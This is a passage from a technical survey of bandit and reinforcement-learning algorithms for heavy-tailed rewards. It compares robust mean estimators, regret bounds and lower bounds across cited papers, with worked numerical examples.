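For m = 0, this is n⁻⁴. For m = −4.5, it is n^(−1.21), and the exponent approaches −1 as m falls further. A very low reward is less likely than a mildly low one, but it takes fewer of them to make the algorithm abandon the action. With m = −4.5 and a million rounds, about one such reward is enough. The opposite mistake, overrating the bad action for most of the run, would require a number of high rewards proportional to n, and the probability of that is exponentially small in n.

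The tail is somewhat lighter if the lowest possible reward has positive probability, because no reward can fall below that value and an unlucky streak therefore has to last longer. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means of 0.5 and 0.4, for example, the chance falls like x^(−1.36). The tail is still a power law, and its exponent approaches −1 as the gap between the means shrinks.

This leaves no safety margin if the noise is larger than the algorithm assumes. Suppose the algorithm is designed for normal rewards with variance 1, but the true variance is v. The exponent of the regret tail becomes −1/v, and for v above 1 the expected regret over n rounds grows at least roughly like n^(1−1/v). If v is 1.1, this growth term is about n^0.09, which breaks the logarithmic guarantee but is only about 3.5 at a million rounds. If v is 4, it is n^0.75, or about 32,000 at a million rounds.

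Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect. Fan and Glynn consider rewards in which part of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next play. If half of each deviation carries over, expected regret grows at least roughly as fast as n^(2/3), even if the algorithm assumes the correct variance.

More exploration makes the regret tail lighter. Multiplying the algorithm's squared margin by 1+b makes it explore 1+b times as much, and the chance of regret above x then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)). Expected regret also rises by a factor of 1+b, and Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can get this lighter tail with a smaller increase. In their simulations with normal rewards and 7,000 rounds, raising b from 0 to 0.75 changed the tail exponent from about −1 to about −1.75, as predicted.

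The version of UCB derived above, with δ = t⁻⁴, corresponds to b = 3. Its expected regret is about four times the minimum when the noise is normal with variance 1, but the chance of regret above x falls like x⁻⁴. Its regret also remains logarithmic if the true variance is up to 4. An algorithm with higher average regret may therefore be the better choice when a user gets only one run.

### Heavy-tailed regret and heavy-tailed rewards

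Regret can have a heavy tail even when rewards don't. Fan and Glynn's result applies to rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example. Each time the algorithm plays a worse action, their measure of regret increases by the gap between that action's average reward and the best action's, so one enormous reward can affect regret only by changing which actions the algorithm plays.

An algorithm can also achieve logarithmic expected regret with heavy-tailed rewards if it is given a bound on a suitable moment and doesn't rely on the plain sample mean. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) derives an upper bound on the regret tail of one such algorithm, which achieves the lowest possible expected regret.

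They also show that Fan and Glynn's condition for an exponent of exactly −1 fails for the class of all rewards that satisfy a given moment bound. But their counterexample uses an action whose reward is always exactly 1, so its early rewards can never be unusually low. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that the regret tail is lighter for actions with ordinary noise.

Extra exploration helps much less when rewards are heavy-tailed. In the example with Student's t noise, the chance that one bad first reward excludes the best action for a million rounds is about 1.6 in 10,000. Quadrupling UCB's squared margin lowers it to about 0.2 in 10,000. With normal noise, the same change moves the exponent of the regret tail from −4 to −16.

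## Robust mean estimators for bandits

Robust estimators limit how far a single reward can move the estimate of an action's mean. *Bandits with heavy tail* uses three of them in UCB and shows that a known bound on the variance is enough to get regret of the same order as with sub-Gaussian rewards.

### Three ways to limit an outlier

Suppose an action has produced rewards of 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 980. The average is 100, although nine of the ten are 4 or less.

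The truncated mean sets rewards beyond a cutoff to zero and then averages as usual. With a cutoff of 50, the ten rewards give 20/10 = 2. In the actual estimator the cutoff rises as data come in, and the s-th reward counts only if its absolute value is at most

(vs/log(1/δ))^(1/(1+ε)).

Here δ is the failure probability and v is an upper bound on the average of |reward|^(1+ε). A low cutoff removes too much of the true mean, while a high one lets too many outliers through. With this compromise, the estimate from n rewards is too high by more than

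4 v^(1/(1+ε)) (log(1/δ)/n)^(ε/(1+ε))

with probability at most δ, and the same holds for estimates that are too low.

The truncated mean needs constant time and memory per reward if δ is fixed. But UCB lowers δ over time, which lowers every cutoff, so a reward that was included earlier may have to be dropped later. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards and Information Asymmetry* (2026) uses this estimator but sets the cutoffs from the total number of rounds, which avoids this problem. Another weakness is that the cutoff is centred on zero. Adding 1,000 to every reward does not change which action is best, but it raises the second moment to about a million and makes the guarantee far looser.

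Median-of-means splits the rewards into blocks, averages each block and returns the median of the averages. If the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 980, five consecutive blocks of two have averages 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 492, so the estimate is 2.5. The 980 affects only one block's average. The estimate depends slightly on the order of the data. If 980 were paired with 0 and the equal rewards were paired with each other, it would be 3.

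The guarantee comes from making the blocks large enough that each average has at most a one-in-four chance of being too high by a given amount. The median is too high only if at least half of the k averages are, which has probability at most exp(−k/8). A failure probability of one in a million therefore takes 111 blocks. The resulting error bound is

(12v)^(1/(1+ε)) (16(log(1/δ) + 1/8)/n)^(ε/(1+ε)),

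where v now bounds the average of |reward − mean|^(1+ε), so shifting all rewards makes no difference.

Catoni's estimator changes the definition of the average instead. The ordinary average is the value m at which the deviations X − m add up to zero. Catoni's estimator is the value m at which the sum of ψ(α(X − m)) is zero, where ψ(x) is close to x for small x but grows only logarithmically for large x. One valid choice of ψ(x) is log(1 + x + x²/2) for positive x and −log(1 − x + x²/2) for negative x. The scale α determines where large deviations start to lose influence, and it depends on δ, n and a bound v on the variance.

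Catoni's estimate for the ten rewards is about 19 with δ = 0.1 and v = 100, and about 87 if v is raised to 86,000, roughly the variance of the ten numbers. The estimator has an error bound of 2√(v log(1/δ)/n) when n is at least 4 log(1/δ). *Bandits with heavy tail* uses it only for rewards with finite variance.

The table gives the error bounds for 1,000 rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, at a failure probability of one in a million.

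| Estimator | Error bound | Inputs | Memory | Time per new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated mean | 0.48 | ε, v, δ | constant | constant |
| Median-of-means | 1.7 | δ | order log(1/δ) | order log log(1/δ) |
| Catoni | 0.24 | v, δ | all rewards | grows with n |

For comparison, the plain average's bounds were 0.17 for sub-Gaussian rewards and 31.6 using only the variance. Median-of-means looks poor here partly because the constants in its proof are loose.

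### If the outlier was real

If the ten rewards were the only possible outcomes and were equally likely, the true mean would be 100, and the estimates of 2 and 2.5 would be far too low. An algorithm using these estimates would choose an action that always gives a reward of 10 and lose 90 per round on average.

This is consistent with the guarantees, which allow large errors in small samples. The second moment of these outcomes is about 96,000, so at δ = 0.1 the truncated mean's bound for ten rewards is about 595. With v set correctly, the cutoff passes 980 at the 24th reward, and any later payoffs of 980 count in full. A cutoff fixed at 50 would always exclude them. Median-of-means recovers similarly as its blocks grow. 81% of blocks of two contain no payoff of 980, but the averages of blocks of 100 typically fall within about 30 of the true mean.

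These estimators delay counting rare rewards, genuine or not, until the sample is large enough to estimate how often they occur. If the reward of 980 was a scoring error that occurs one time in ten, the estimators still converge to 100, which is the mean of the proxy reward rather than of the true utility.

### Robust UCB and its regret

Robust UCB replaces UCB's average and margin with a robust estimate and a matching margin. For an action with s plays, the total, or index, is

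estimate + v^(1/(1+ε)) (c log(1/δ)/s)^(ε/(1+ε)),

where c comes from the estimator's error bound. The rest of the argument is the same as for ordinary UCB. With δ = t⁻⁴ in round t, an action whose mean is Δ below the best contributes regret of at most about

8c (2v/Δ)^(1/ε) log n

over n rounds, which is of order (v/Δ)^(1/ε) log n. (*Bandits with heavy tail* prints 2c(v/Δ)^(1/ε) log n. That is 8 times smaller at ε = 1 and about 4,000 times smaller at ε = 0.1, because the proof also loses a factor of two in the margin.)

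When the variance is finite, the regret has the same order as for sub-Gaussian rewards. Catoni's estimator has the constant c = 4, so with variance 1, a gap of 0.5 and a million rounds, the regret bound is 1,768, twice the bound for sub-Gaussian rewards. The algorithm has to play each action about 220 times before Catoni's guarantee applies, so one very low first reward can no longer stop it from playing the best action.

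Robust estimators need much more data when the variance is infinite. Their error shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), so halving it takes 2^((1+ε)/ε) times as many samples. The last column omits constants and logarithms.

| ε | Data needed to halve the error | Increase in regret bound when the gap halves | Worst-case regret over a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 2 times | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 8 times | 4 times | 10,000 |
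| 0.1 | about 2,000 times | about 1,000 times | 285,000 |

No better estimator can avoid this price, because some problems really are that hard. The proof uses two actions that pay either nothing or a fixed prize. The better action has mean 2Δ and the worse one Δ, because it pays the same prize half as often. The moment of order 1+ε is at most 1 for both. For a gap of 0.1, the actions look like this:

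| ε | Prize | Chance with the better action | Chance with the worse action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | about 9.8 million | 1 in 49 million | 1 in 98 million |

An algorithm can distinguish the actions only by counting prizes. At ε = 0.1, it would most likely receive none in a million rounds.

As in the earlier argument about unknown tails, a consistent algorithm must play the worse action at least about (log n)/d times, where d is at most the KL divergence between the two reward distributions. When prizes are rare, this divergence is about 0.15 times the better action's chance of a prize, so the regret is at least about 3.3 log n/(2Δ)^(1/ε).

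This lower bound matches the upper bound in its dependence on n and Δ, but the constants can differ by a factor that grows exponentially in 1/ε and is too large to ignore at ε = 0.1. Cheng, Zhou and Ji noted in *Taming Heavy-Tailed Losses in Adversarial Bandits and the Best-of-Both-Worlds Setting* (2024) that papers in this area usually leave out such factors.

### When the tail is unknown

The median-of-means estimate can be computed without a known bound on the moments, but the index cannot, because its margin contains the moment bound v and ε. *Bandits with heavy tail* is therefore wrong when it says that median-of-means gives its regret bound without a known moment bound. The guarantee fails if v is set too low, and the algorithm explores too much if v is set too high. At ε = 0.5, overestimating v tenfold multiplies the regret bound by 100.

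Genalti, Marsigli and colleagues (2023), in *(ε, u)-Adaptive Regret Minimization in Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, proved that without a further assumption, no algorithm that lacks ε and u can match the worst-case regret achievable when they are known. If two problem classes have finite variance and the second allows a moment bound 10,000 times larger, any algorithm that doesn't know which class it faces must exceed the ideal rate for one of them by a factor of order 10. Not knowing ε increases regret by a factor of up to order n^(1/16), which is only 2.4 at a million rounds, but this was a first lower bound and the true factor is higher.

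Genalti and Metelli later worked out how much higher. The table shows the power of n in the worst-case regret, ignoring logarithms.

| ε | ε and v known | Only ε known | Neither known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The middle column is for algorithms that balance worst-case regret against regret on fixed problems. The last column shows the best possible rates for algorithms that keep the balanced rate of n^(2/3) at ε = 1. An algorithm could do better at some smaller ε by giving up that rate. When ε is 0.1, the missing knowledge makes regret grow only slightly faster, because regret grows almost linearly in n even for algorithms that have that knowledge.

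The algorithm plays all actions in turn for a fixed trial period, compares them by median-of-means, and plays the winner for the rest of the run, so it cannot correct a wrong choice. With two actions and a million rounds, the trial period lasts about 13,300 rounds, and the algorithm compares the median of 338 block means for each action.

To do better, an algorithm needs an assumption that limits how much rare, very large rewards can raise an action's mean. The most common one is truncated non-positivity, which requires that, for every cutoff M, the best action's rewards with absolute value above M contribute zero or less to its mean. Discarding those rewards then never lowers the mean, so truncation doesn't make the best action look worse than it is.

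Under this assumption, Genalti and colleagues' algorithm AdaR-UCB nearly matches Robust UCB without knowing ε or v. It plays each chosen action twice, adding one reward to a sample that sets the cutoff and the other to a sample used to compute the truncated mean and its variance. The cutoff is the value at which a weighted count of rewards equals about 5.8 log(1/δ). Rewards beyond the cutoff count as 1, and smaller ones count as the square of their ratio to the cutoff.

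However, the assumption is restrictive, because with M = 0 it requires the best action's mean reward to be at most zero. Subtracting a constant from all rewards sometimes helps, but not if the upper tail is a power law and the lower tail is bounded, as with customer spending. The assumption is more natural for losses, such as network delays, where the extreme values are bad.

AdaR-UCB also needs enough non-zero rewards to set its cutoff. In a run of a million rounds where one customer in 1,000 buys something, it has to show each version of a product about 315,000 times before it can compute an index for that version.

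### A broader condition

Do and Nguyen (2026), in *Visible Tails*, propose a condition that allows power-law rewards. It applies to every set of the best action's possible rewards whose total probability *p* is at most some limit *q*. After about 1/*p* plays, an algorithm has typically not seen any reward in the set. The condition requires the set's contribution to the action's mean to be at most a fixed multiple *a* of the standard error of the average of 1/*p* samples from the remaining rewards.

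For a Pareto reward with index 1.5, removing the top 1% of rewards lowers the mean by about 2.7 standard errors, and removing the top 0.01% lowers it by about 1.9. The ordinary rewards vary enough to justify caution. By contrast, the earlier action gave a reward of 0.5 except for a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1,000. Without the rare reward, its rewards don't vary at all, so the condition fails for every a unless q is below 0.001. All symmetric distributions with a finite mean, including Student's t noise with more than one degree of freedom, meet the condition with a = 1.22 and q = 0.25.

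The VT-UCB algorithm first takes the median of a separate sample as its centre. It then discards a fixed number of the rewards furthest from that centre and averages the rest. The margin depends on the spread of the rewards it keeps. Given a and q, VT-UCB has logarithmic regret whenever the best action meets the condition and all means are finite, even if no higher moment exists.

Do and Nguyen also prove a converse. Suppose an algorithm has the usual logarithmic guarantee whenever the best action's reward is constant. Then there are values of a and q, depending on the constants in that guarantee, such that for every best-action distribution that violates the condition, the algorithm's regret grows like a power of n in some problem. Within this framework, the condition is therefore both necessary and sufficient, up to the constants.

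The drawback is the size of those constants. In a run of a million rounds, VT-UCB needs about 3,100 initial plays of each action if q = 0.25, but about 664,000 if q is just under 0.001, as the jackpot example requires. The proven bound is looser still. For a = 2.7 and a worse action with standard deviation 1 and a gap of 0.5, the bound on that action's plays is larger than the total number of rounds in any run shorter than about 20 billion rounds.

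The algorithm also needs a and q as inputs. Do and Nguyen prove that no algorithm without them has logarithmic regret on every problem that meets the condition. Letting the inputs grow slowly over time gives regret only slightly above logarithmic, the same compromise Ashutosh and colleagues found for unknown σ.

### Random exploration and changing rewards

Robust UCB's worst-case regret exceeds the lower bound by a factor of (log n)^(ε/(1+ε)), or about 3.7 for a million rounds with finite variance. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Heavy Tailed Rewards* that no tighter analysis can remove this factor. In their counterexample, rewards are constant, but Robust UCB still explores even though there is no noise to average out.

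Lee and colleagues replace the margin with a random bonus that shrinks as an action is played more. The bonus needs a heavier tail than the estimation error so that the algorithm sometimes plays an action whose reward it has underestimated. This removes the logarithm of n from the worst-case bound but leaves a factor of log K, where K is the number of actions. On a fixed problem, the bound can be worse than Robust UCB's, because it grows like (log n)^((1+ε)/ε), which is (log n)³ at ε = 0.5.

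Their estimator needs ε but not v. It uses a generalised version of Catoni's function with a scale c that the user chooses. However, the bound on its error probability depends on v. At ε = 1, with a second moment of 100 and c = 1, the bound contains a factor of e⁵⁰. Setting c = 10 reduces the factor to e^0.5, but choosing c well requires some idea of v. *Minimax Optimal Bandits for Heavy Tail Rewards* (Lee and Lim, 2022) also removed the factor of log K. According to Genalti and colleagues, both methods have regret bounds that grow exponentially in v.

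All these methods assume that each action's reward distribution stays the same. In an adversarial bandit, an opponent can choose a different distribution each round, and regret compares the algorithm with the best single action in hindsight. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* (2025) lists only three earlier works on heavy-tailed bandits that allow reward distributions to change.

Algorithms for this setting usually divide each observed loss by the probability of playing the action that produced it. If the probability was 1%, a loss of −50 becomes −5,000, and one such value can push the algorithm strongly towards that action. Methods from 2022 lowered the cutoff for actions they rarely played. A lower cutoff can remove too much of the best action's loss when the algorithm rarely plays that action, so the proofs assumed the loss version of truncated non-positivity.

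Cheng and colleagues removed that assumption with an update rule that tolerates large negative values, so the cutoff no longer has to shrink with the probability. Their combined algorithm works for both fixed and adversarial distributions without requiring the user to specify which applies, and its guarantees hold with high probability instead of only on average. But it requires ε and v as inputs, and its bound for fixed distributions contains (log n)⁴ instead of log n, which is about 2,600 times larger at a million rounds. Another algorithm, uniINF, requires neither parameter but still relies on the assumption.

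### Action probabilities for offline evaluation

Companies often want to use old logs to estimate how a new policy would have performed. Inverse propensity weighting does this by dividing each logged reward by the probability with which the old algorithm chose that action. Suppose the new policy always chooses action B. If the old algorithm chose B with probability 0.1 and received 5, that round counts as 50, and rounds with other actions count as zero. The estimate is correct on average only if the recorded probabilities are right. Ordinary UCB chooses B with a probability of either 0 or 1, so this method can't use its logs to estimate what B would have earned in rounds where UCB chose another action. With random bonuses, the probabilities lie between 0 and 1 but may have no simple formula.

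Boltzmann exploration chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their scaled average rewards. In *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right*, Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) showed that the standard version is suboptimal for any scale that only rises or only falls over time. They proposed a better version that uses random bonuses and extended it to heavy-tailed rewards.

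Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Boltzmann Exploration for Heavy-Tailed Bandits*, give an algorithm that has explicit probabilities for choosing each arm and achieves the best possible worst-case regret rate under the moment condition, without an extra logarithm of n or K. Its regret on fixed problems is also logarithmic. They report that its regret is competitive with that of other recent methods and that its offline evaluation is more stable.

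*A General Recipe for the Analysis of Randomized Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithms* (Baudry, Suzuki and Honda, 2023) analyses an algorithm called MED, which is at least a partial exception to Park and colleagues' claim that earlier robust methods lack closed-form probabilities. MED computes its action probabilities explicitly, covers heavy-tailed rewards with a known moment bound, and achieves the smallest possible constant in front of log n. But each probability depends on a divergence that the algorithm has to find by numerical optimisation.

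Logged rewards stay heavy-tailed even when the action probabilities are exact. Dividing each reward by its action's probability turns a payoff of 980 at probability 0.1 into 9,800, so offline estimates need robust methods too. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for logs with heavy-tailed rewards or unreliable probabilities.

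### Experiments

Most of the evidence for these algorithms comes from proofs and simulations. In their simulations, Lee and colleagues (2020) used Pareto noise, shifted to have mean zero, with tail indices of 1.15, 1.55 and 1.95. When they tested the estimators alone, their own estimator and the truncated mean generally did better than the plain average, but median-of-means did worse.

The bandit tests used indices of 1.15 and 1.55. Robust UCB performed so poorly in them that its margin was multiplied by a tuned constant. Random bonuses did only slightly better than this tuned version with a gap of 0.8, but much better with gaps of 0.3 and 0.1. The competing methods were tuned by grid search, which a user who gets only one run can't do.

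These simulations also leave out the hardest cases. With an index of 1.55 and a minimum of 1 before the shift, shifted Pareto noise never falls more than about 1.8 below its mean, so it has no extreme low values. Every action also has the same noise, so an estimator that misses rare large rewards underestimates all actions by similar amounts and can still rank them correctly. A harder test would give the rare large rewards to only one action.

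Tests on real rewards are rare. Baudry and colleagues also used synthetic problems. *Pareto Optimal Risk-Agnostic Distributional Bandits with Heavy-Tail Rewards* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, and reports experiments on both real-world applications and synthetic problems. Spending logs like those from eBay or ShareChat would make a useful benchmark, because their large payoffs are real and their tails don't follow a formula that the researchers chose.

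## Heavy-tailed rewards in linear bandits and reinforcement learning

In the bandit problems above, an enormous reward distorts the estimate for only the action that produced it. Most practical systems share what they learn between actions, so one outlier can distort many decisions. A shop with 100,000 products, for example, can't show each one hundreds of times, so it describes products and customers by features and fits one formula to all the rewards. In reinforcement learning, the estimated value of a state also depends on rewards from later states, so an outlier can distort the estimates for earlier states too.

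### Linear bandits

In a linear bandit, each action has a known list of d features, x, and its mean reward is the weighted sum ⟨x, θ⟩ for some unknown weights θ. The standard algorithm for light-tailed noise, a version of UCB, estimates θ by least squares. It then picks the action with the highest predicted reward under any weights that fit the data nearly as well as the estimate.

The effect of an outlier reward depends on which action it follows. Suppose actions have one feature, x, and 99 past actions had x = 0.1 while one had x = 1. An error of 50 in one of the 99 rewards shifts the estimated weight by about 2.5. The same error in the reward for x = 1 shifts it by about 25, because that one observation has about half the total influence on the fit.

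Early algorithms for heavy tails adapted the estimators from the previous section. *Efficient Algorithms for Generalized Linear Bandits with Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes their drawbacks. MENU, a median-of-means method, plays each chosen action several times, fits a separate regression to each series of rewards, and keeps the fit closest to the others. This works only if the same action stays available, which it doesn't if every customer arrives with different features. TOFU, a truncation method, has to reprocess all past rewards in every round. A third approach averages medians, but it needs symmetric noise and so many repetitions that it could try only about 100 different actions in a million rounds.

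Xue and colleagues' own truncation method processes each reward once. It multiplies the reward's size by a measure of how unusual the action's features are, and sets the reward to zero if the product is too large. The cutoff would therefore be stricter for the outlier at x = 1 than for the one at x = 0.1. Like the truncated mean, this method depends on the raw size of rewards, so it explores too much when rewards are large but hardly noisy.

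### Heavy-OFUL

Heavy-OFUL, the algorithm Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) present in *Tackling Heavy-Tailed Rewards in Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, avoids both repeated plays and raw moments. It replaces the squared error z²/2 with the Huber loss, which equals z²/2 for errors up to a threshold τ and τ|z| − τ²/2 for larger ones. With τ = 3, an error of 50 affects the fit no more than an error of 3.

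In each round, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It divides each past error by a noise scale, so that rewards from quiet rounds count for more. The scale is at least the round's noise level and is larger for unusual features.
2. It sets a lower threshold τ for rewards from actions with unusual features. If ε is below 1, τ also rises over time, because a fixed threshold would leave a permanent bias.
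3. It estimates θ by minimising the total Huber loss.
4. It picks the action with the highest predicted reward under any θ close enough to the estimate.

Let ν be a round's noise level, defined so that ν^(1+ε) is the average of |noise|^(1+ε). For ε = 1, this is the standard deviation. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret over T rounds is at most

d · T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) · (√(ν₁² + … + ν_T²) + 1).

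With ε = 0.5 and a million rounds, the factor that is a power of T equals 10. If ν = 1 in every round, the square root is 1,000 and the bound is about 10,000d, which is the usual T^(1/(1+ε)) rate. If ν = 1 in only 1% of the rounds and 0 in the rest, the square root is 100 and the bound falls to about 1,000d.

Heavy-OFUL needs to know ε and observe the noise level of every round, which is rarely possible in practice. Huang and colleagues tested it with 10 features, 10,000 rounds and only five runs. The noise followed Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom, multiplied in each round by a random factor between 1 and 100. They report that Heavy-OFUL did better than MENU and TOFU, but the test favors it because, unlike them, it exploits differences in noise level.

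Heavy-OFUL also refits θ to all past data in every round. Even with one pass per round, a million rounds require reading about 500 billion records. *Heavy-tailed Linear Bandits* presents Hvt-UCB, which updates the previous estimate using only the newest reward. Its computation per round stays constant, and its regret bound has the same order as Heavy-OFUL's.

### How much the number of features matters

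Huang and colleagues call their bound optimal in both d and T. Tajdini, Scarlett and Jamieson (2025) point out in *Improved Regret Bounds for Linear Bandits with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that several papers have misread the lower bound behind this claim. The proof is correct, but it uses rewards whose moment of order 1+ε grows with d. If the moment stays constant, the true dependence on d is weaker. The table gives the factor that multiplies T^(1/(1+ε)) for 100 features, omitting constants and logarithms.

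| ε | Proven minimum | Tajdini and colleagues' algorithm | Heavy-OFUL's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 22 | 46 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 15 | 100 |

When the variance is infinite, a gap therefore remains between what algorithms achieve and the known lower bound. The improved algorithm also assumes a fixed set of actions, whereas Heavy-OFUL allows the set to change every round.

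The lower bound comes from problems in which a rare prize depends on many choices. Each action combines d two-way choices, and the better option in each pair contributes twice as much to the chance of a prize. With d = 10, ε = 0.5 and a million rounds, the prize is about 464. An algorithm that always chose correctly would win it about 100 times, and one that always chose wrongly about 50 times. Getting one of the ten choices wrong in every round lowers the expected number of prizes from 100 to 95, while chance alone makes the number vary by about 10. The algorithm also can't tell from a prize which of the ten choices helped.

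### Beyond linear formulas

*Catoni Contextual Bandits are Robust to Heavy-tailed Rewards* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) allows the mean reward to be any function from a given class, which can include nonlinear functions. The method requires finite variance, and its main achievement is to remove most of the dependence on the largest possible reward.

The obvious approach would be to compute each function's squared errors and average them robustly. But a squared error contains the square of the reward, so estimating its mean with the usual guarantees requires a finite fourth moment. Ye and colleagues instead compare two functions f and g on the same reward y:

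(f − y)² − (g − y)² = (f − g)² + 2(f − g)(g − y).

The y² terms cancel. Only the last term depends on the reward, and it is linear in the reward, so a finite variance is enough. The algorithm applies Catoni's estimator to these terms and chooses the function with the best worst-case comparison against the other functions. It keeps every function close to this one and picks the action with the highest reward predicted by any of them.

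If the algorithm knows the variance σ² of each round's reward, its regret is at most of order

√((σ₁² + … + σ_T²) · D · log N) + D · log N.

Here N is the number of functions needed to approximate the class. D is the eluder dimension of the class, which is roughly the number of times a function that fits all earlier data well can still be wrong about a new action. For linear functions, D is about d. The range R appears only in logarithmic factors.

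Most earlier bounds for nonlinear classes multiply the second term by R. Suppose mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 20, and rewards can reach R = 10,000. With D log N = 100 and a million rounds, the first term is about 200,000. The second term of the earlier bounds is a million, which is the most any algorithm could lose, so those bounds guarantee nothing. The second term of Ye and colleagues' bound is about 100.

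Ye and colleagues prove that regret has to depend on the reward variance of the actions the algorithm tries, not just that of the best action. A noise-free best action helps little if a noisy action might be better, because the algorithm still has to test the noisy one.

If the variances are unknown, a second algorithm sorts rounds into levels by how uncertain their predictions were. It then estimates one total variance for each level instead of a separate variance for each round. This raises the main term of the regret bound by a factor of √D.

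The second algorithm needs a bound on the fourth moment, which can bring back the dependence on the range R. For noise with tail index 3, a common estimate for stock returns, the variance stays bounded as R grows, but the fourth moment grows in proportion to R. The second term of the regret bound contains the square root of the fourth moment, so it grows like √R. The dependence on R is therefore logarithmic only if the fourth moment stays bounded.

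Using medians avoids moment conditions if the noise is symmetric. Chatterjee and Sen (2021), in *Regret Minimization in Isotonic, Heavy-Tailed Contextual Bandits via Adaptive Confidence Bands*, study two actions whose mean rewards never fall as a single feature increases. They fit a rising curve to the median reward and prove that their confidence bands are valid even for Cauchy noise. But the method would fail for customer spending, because most visitors buy nothing and the median is therefore zero for every product.

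### Rewards over many steps

When rewards are bounded, the hard part of reinforcement learning is usually learning the transitions, meaning which states follow which actions. Many analyses simply treat the rewards as known. Zhuang and Sui (2021), in *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that this simplification fails when the variance is infinite. For S states, A actions per state and T steps, every algorithm has regret of at least order

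(SA)^(ε/(1+ε)) · T^(1/(1+ε))

on some problem. In effect, each pair of a state and an action can be one arm of the rare-prize bandit from the previous section. The regret from learning transitions grows only like √T, so for any ε below 1 the rewards eventually become the harder part.

"Eventually" can be a long time, as the upper bound for Zhuang and Sui's first algorithm, Heavy-UCRL2, illustrates. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

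D·S·√(AT) + (SAT)^(1/(1+ε)).

Here D is the diameter, the expected number of steps needed to get from one state to another in the worst case. With 10 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 20, the reward term exceeds the transition term after about 630 steps if ε = 0.1, but only after about 1.6 billion steps if ε = 0.5.

Heavy-UCRL2 modifies UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps a confidence range for every transition probability and every mean reward. UCRL2 finds the best policy for the most favourable decision process within those ranges. It follows that policy until the number of times it has tried some action in some state has doubled, then recalculates the ranges and the policy. Heavy-UCRL2 changes only the reward estimates, using a robust mean and a wider confidence range.

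Their second algorithm, Heavy-Q-Learning, doesn't estimate transitions at all. It stores a value Q for each action in each state and updates it after every step:

new Q = (1 − α) · old Q + α · (truncated reward + value of the next state + bonus).

The step size α shrinks with more visits, and the bonus encourages exploration. The truncated reward is the observed reward, or zero if that reward exceeds the truncated mean's cutoff. The cutoff rises with the number of visits. In the 10-state example with a million steps, a moment bound of 1, ε = 0.5 and an overall failure probability of 5%, it is about 2.8 after 100 visits and about 61 after 10,000. Truncation suits this algorithm because it doesn't require storing past rewards, while median-of-means would have to reprocess them at every step.

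For tasks divided into episodes of H steps, the regret of Heavy-Q-Learning matches the lower bound in S, A and T but is larger by a factor of H. The algorithm also needs to know the largest possible mean reward, because it starts with optimistic value estimates.

Zhuang and Sui tested both algorithms on two small synthetic problems, SixArms and DoubleChain, with 30 random seeds each. The noise was symmetric with tail index 1.1. Standard Q-learning and a Bayesian method called PSRL earned more reward at first but settled on inferior policies. The robust algorithms explored longer and earned more in total.

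In their experiments, Zhuang and Sui searched for a factor between 0.01 and 1 by which to shrink the confidence intervals. Shrinking them improves practical performance but removes the guarantee. UCRL2 with intervals wide enough to be valid for the plain average performed so badly that they left it out of the results. It chose actions almost at random, as the earlier calculation for UCB would predict.

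### Linear Markov decision processes

Tables of values are impractical when there are millions of states. In a linear Markov decision process, the mean reward and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of each state and action. Huang and colleagues extended Heavy-OFUL to this setting as Heavy-LSVI-UCB.

The algorithm estimates rewards and future values separately. It uses Huber regression for the rewards, which can be very large, and weighted least squares for the value of the next state, which is bounded because it is an expected total reward. Unlike Heavy-OFUL, the algorithm doesn't need to observe the noise level, because it estimates that level with a second Huber regression on the sizes of past errors.

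Their lower bound on regret is of order

dHK^(1/(1+ε)) + d√(H³K),

where d is the number of features, H the number of steps in an episode, and K the number of episodes. The first term comes from learning rewards and the second from learning transitions. For ε = 0.5 and a million episodes, K^(1/(1+ε)) is 10,000, while √K is 1,000.

The transition term has an extra factor of √H, so the reward term is not always ten times larger. At these values of ε and K, the two terms are equal when episodes last 100 steps, and the reward term is larger only when episodes are shorter. The factor d in the reward term also needs the correction from Tajdini and colleagues, because the proof chains together H copies of the same bandit problems whose moments grow with d. This correction does not change how the term grows with K.

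Huang and colleagues state that Heavy-LSVI-UCB matches this lower bound, but their full theorem doesn't support that when the noise has infinite variance. To estimate the noise level, the algorithm needs |noise|^(1+ε) to have a finite moment of order 1+ε′, so the noise must have a finite moment of order (1+ε)(1+ε′). If the variance is infinite, this product is below 2, and one of the theorem's additional terms grows faster than K^(1/(1+ε)).

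For example, suppose the noise has a tail index just above 1.6 and we set ε = 0.5. The additional term grows like K^0.79, which for a million episodes is about 56,000 instead of 10,000. Another term grows like K^((1−ε)/(2ε)), which equals K at ε = 1/3, so the bound no longer guarantees any learning there.

### Temporal-difference learning

Heavy-Q-Learning belongs to a family of methods called temporal-difference learning, which update the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one. The basic update is

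V(s) ← V(s) + α · (r + γV(s′) − V(s)),

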